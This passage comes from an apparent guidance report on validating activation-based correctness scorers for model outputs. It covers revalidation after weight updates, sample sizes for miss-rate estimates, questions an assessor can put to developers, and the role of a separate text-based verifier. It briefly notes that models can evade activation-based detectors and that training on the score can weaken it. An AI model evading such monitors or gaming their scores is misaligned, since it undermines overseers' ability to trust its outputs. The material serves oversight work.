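For mathematics, an auditor may not need the generator's activations, since the hidden states of other models, including one built only to turn text into vectors, did about as well in tests by Ashuach and colleagues. An auditor could run the text through an open model and train a scorer on that model's hidden states, but would have to confirm that this works on complete solutions. For factual claims, this approach would lose the small advantage of using the generator's own states.

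### New weights, new validation

After a developer updates the generator's weights, an old scorer still produces scores, but nothing indicates whether they are still meaningful. The developer should therefore validate the scorer again after every weight change, including small rounds of fine-tuning. The developer should also check it after changing the prompt or sampling settings, because these changes can shift the appropriate threshold even if the scorer still ranks solutions well.

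The check needs fresh solutions from the updated generator, because its mistakes may change along with its vectors. The precision of the measured miss rate depends on the number of wrong solutions. If a scorer misses 20 of 100 wrong solutions, the 95% margin of error on its miss rate is about 8 percentage points. With 1,000 wrong solutions, the margin is 2.5 points, but a generator that is right 95% of the time must write about 20,000 solutions to produce that many. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 wrong solutions with no misses.

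When a company retrains its model, it can readily automate the scorer's update for mathematics and code, where programs supply the labels. For subjects that need expert labels, each update takes more of the experts' time, so developers will be tempted to keep using the old scorer.

Even a freshly validated scorer has limits as a safeguard, because models and inputs can evade activation-based detectors.

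### What to ask for before relying on a score

An assessor should ask the developer for evidence about the specific use of the score, which a benchmark AUROC doesn't provide:

- **The labels.** Who or what decided that the training outputs were correct, and could the outputs that the score will judge fool the same checker?
- **Errors at the working threshold.** How many wrong outputs does the score miss, how many good ones does it flag, and how many test cases do these figures rest on?
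- **Confident mistakes.** What is the miss rate on wrong outputs that the model accepts when asked about them?
- **Overlap.** Of the outputs that the score misses, how many do the other checks miss too?
- **Simpler explanations.** Does the score beat visible features and output probabilities on the same outputs?
- **Version.** Which weights and prompts did the developer validate, and what triggers the next validation?
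- **Use in training.** Has anyone trained the generator on the score, or used it to choose between versions of the model? Either can weaken the link between the score and correctness.
- **Outside access.** Can someone independent run the test again, with problems that the developer hasn't seen?

If the developer can't answer the questions about confident mistakes and overlap, the assessor should treat the score as a way to decide what to review first. A low score is a reason to look more closely, but a high score shouldn't exempt an output from other checks. The operator should also send a random sample of high-scoring outputs for review, because reviewing only flagged outputs can't reveal the mistakes the score misses.

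A separate text-based verifier is worth keeping for hard problems, where Li and Zhu found the larger PRM more accurate than HSRM. It is also needed when a wrong output could do serious harm, when a decision requires reasons, and after an update until the new validation is complete. It should preferably come from a different model family and be able to run code or look up facts, because a verifier that shares the generator's training and evidence is more likely to repeat its mistakes. To save compute, the operator can have the verifier read every high-stakes output and, among the rest, only those with low scores and the random sample.

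The case for dropping the text-reading verifier is strongest for tasks like school mathematics, where HSRM nearly matched the PRM and HSRM's errors are easy to measure against an answer key. A bad pick on such a task gives the user one wrong answer, which they might have got from a single attempt anyway.
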